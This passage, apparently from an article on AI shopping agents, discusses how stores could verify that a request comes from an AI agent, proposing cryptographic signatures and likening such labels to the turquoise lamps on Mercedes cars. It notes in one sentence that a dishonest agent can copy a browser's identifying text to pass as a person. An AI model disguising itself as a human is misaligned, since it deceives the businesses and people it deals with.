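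A store also needs a way to check the label. Browsers identify themselves with a line of text that any program can copy, so a dishonest agent can easily pass as a person. A cryptographic signature could prove which company's software sent a request without revealing who the customer was. Even then, the label would be like the turquoise lamps on Mercedes cars, which show that a machine is in control but not what it is going to do.
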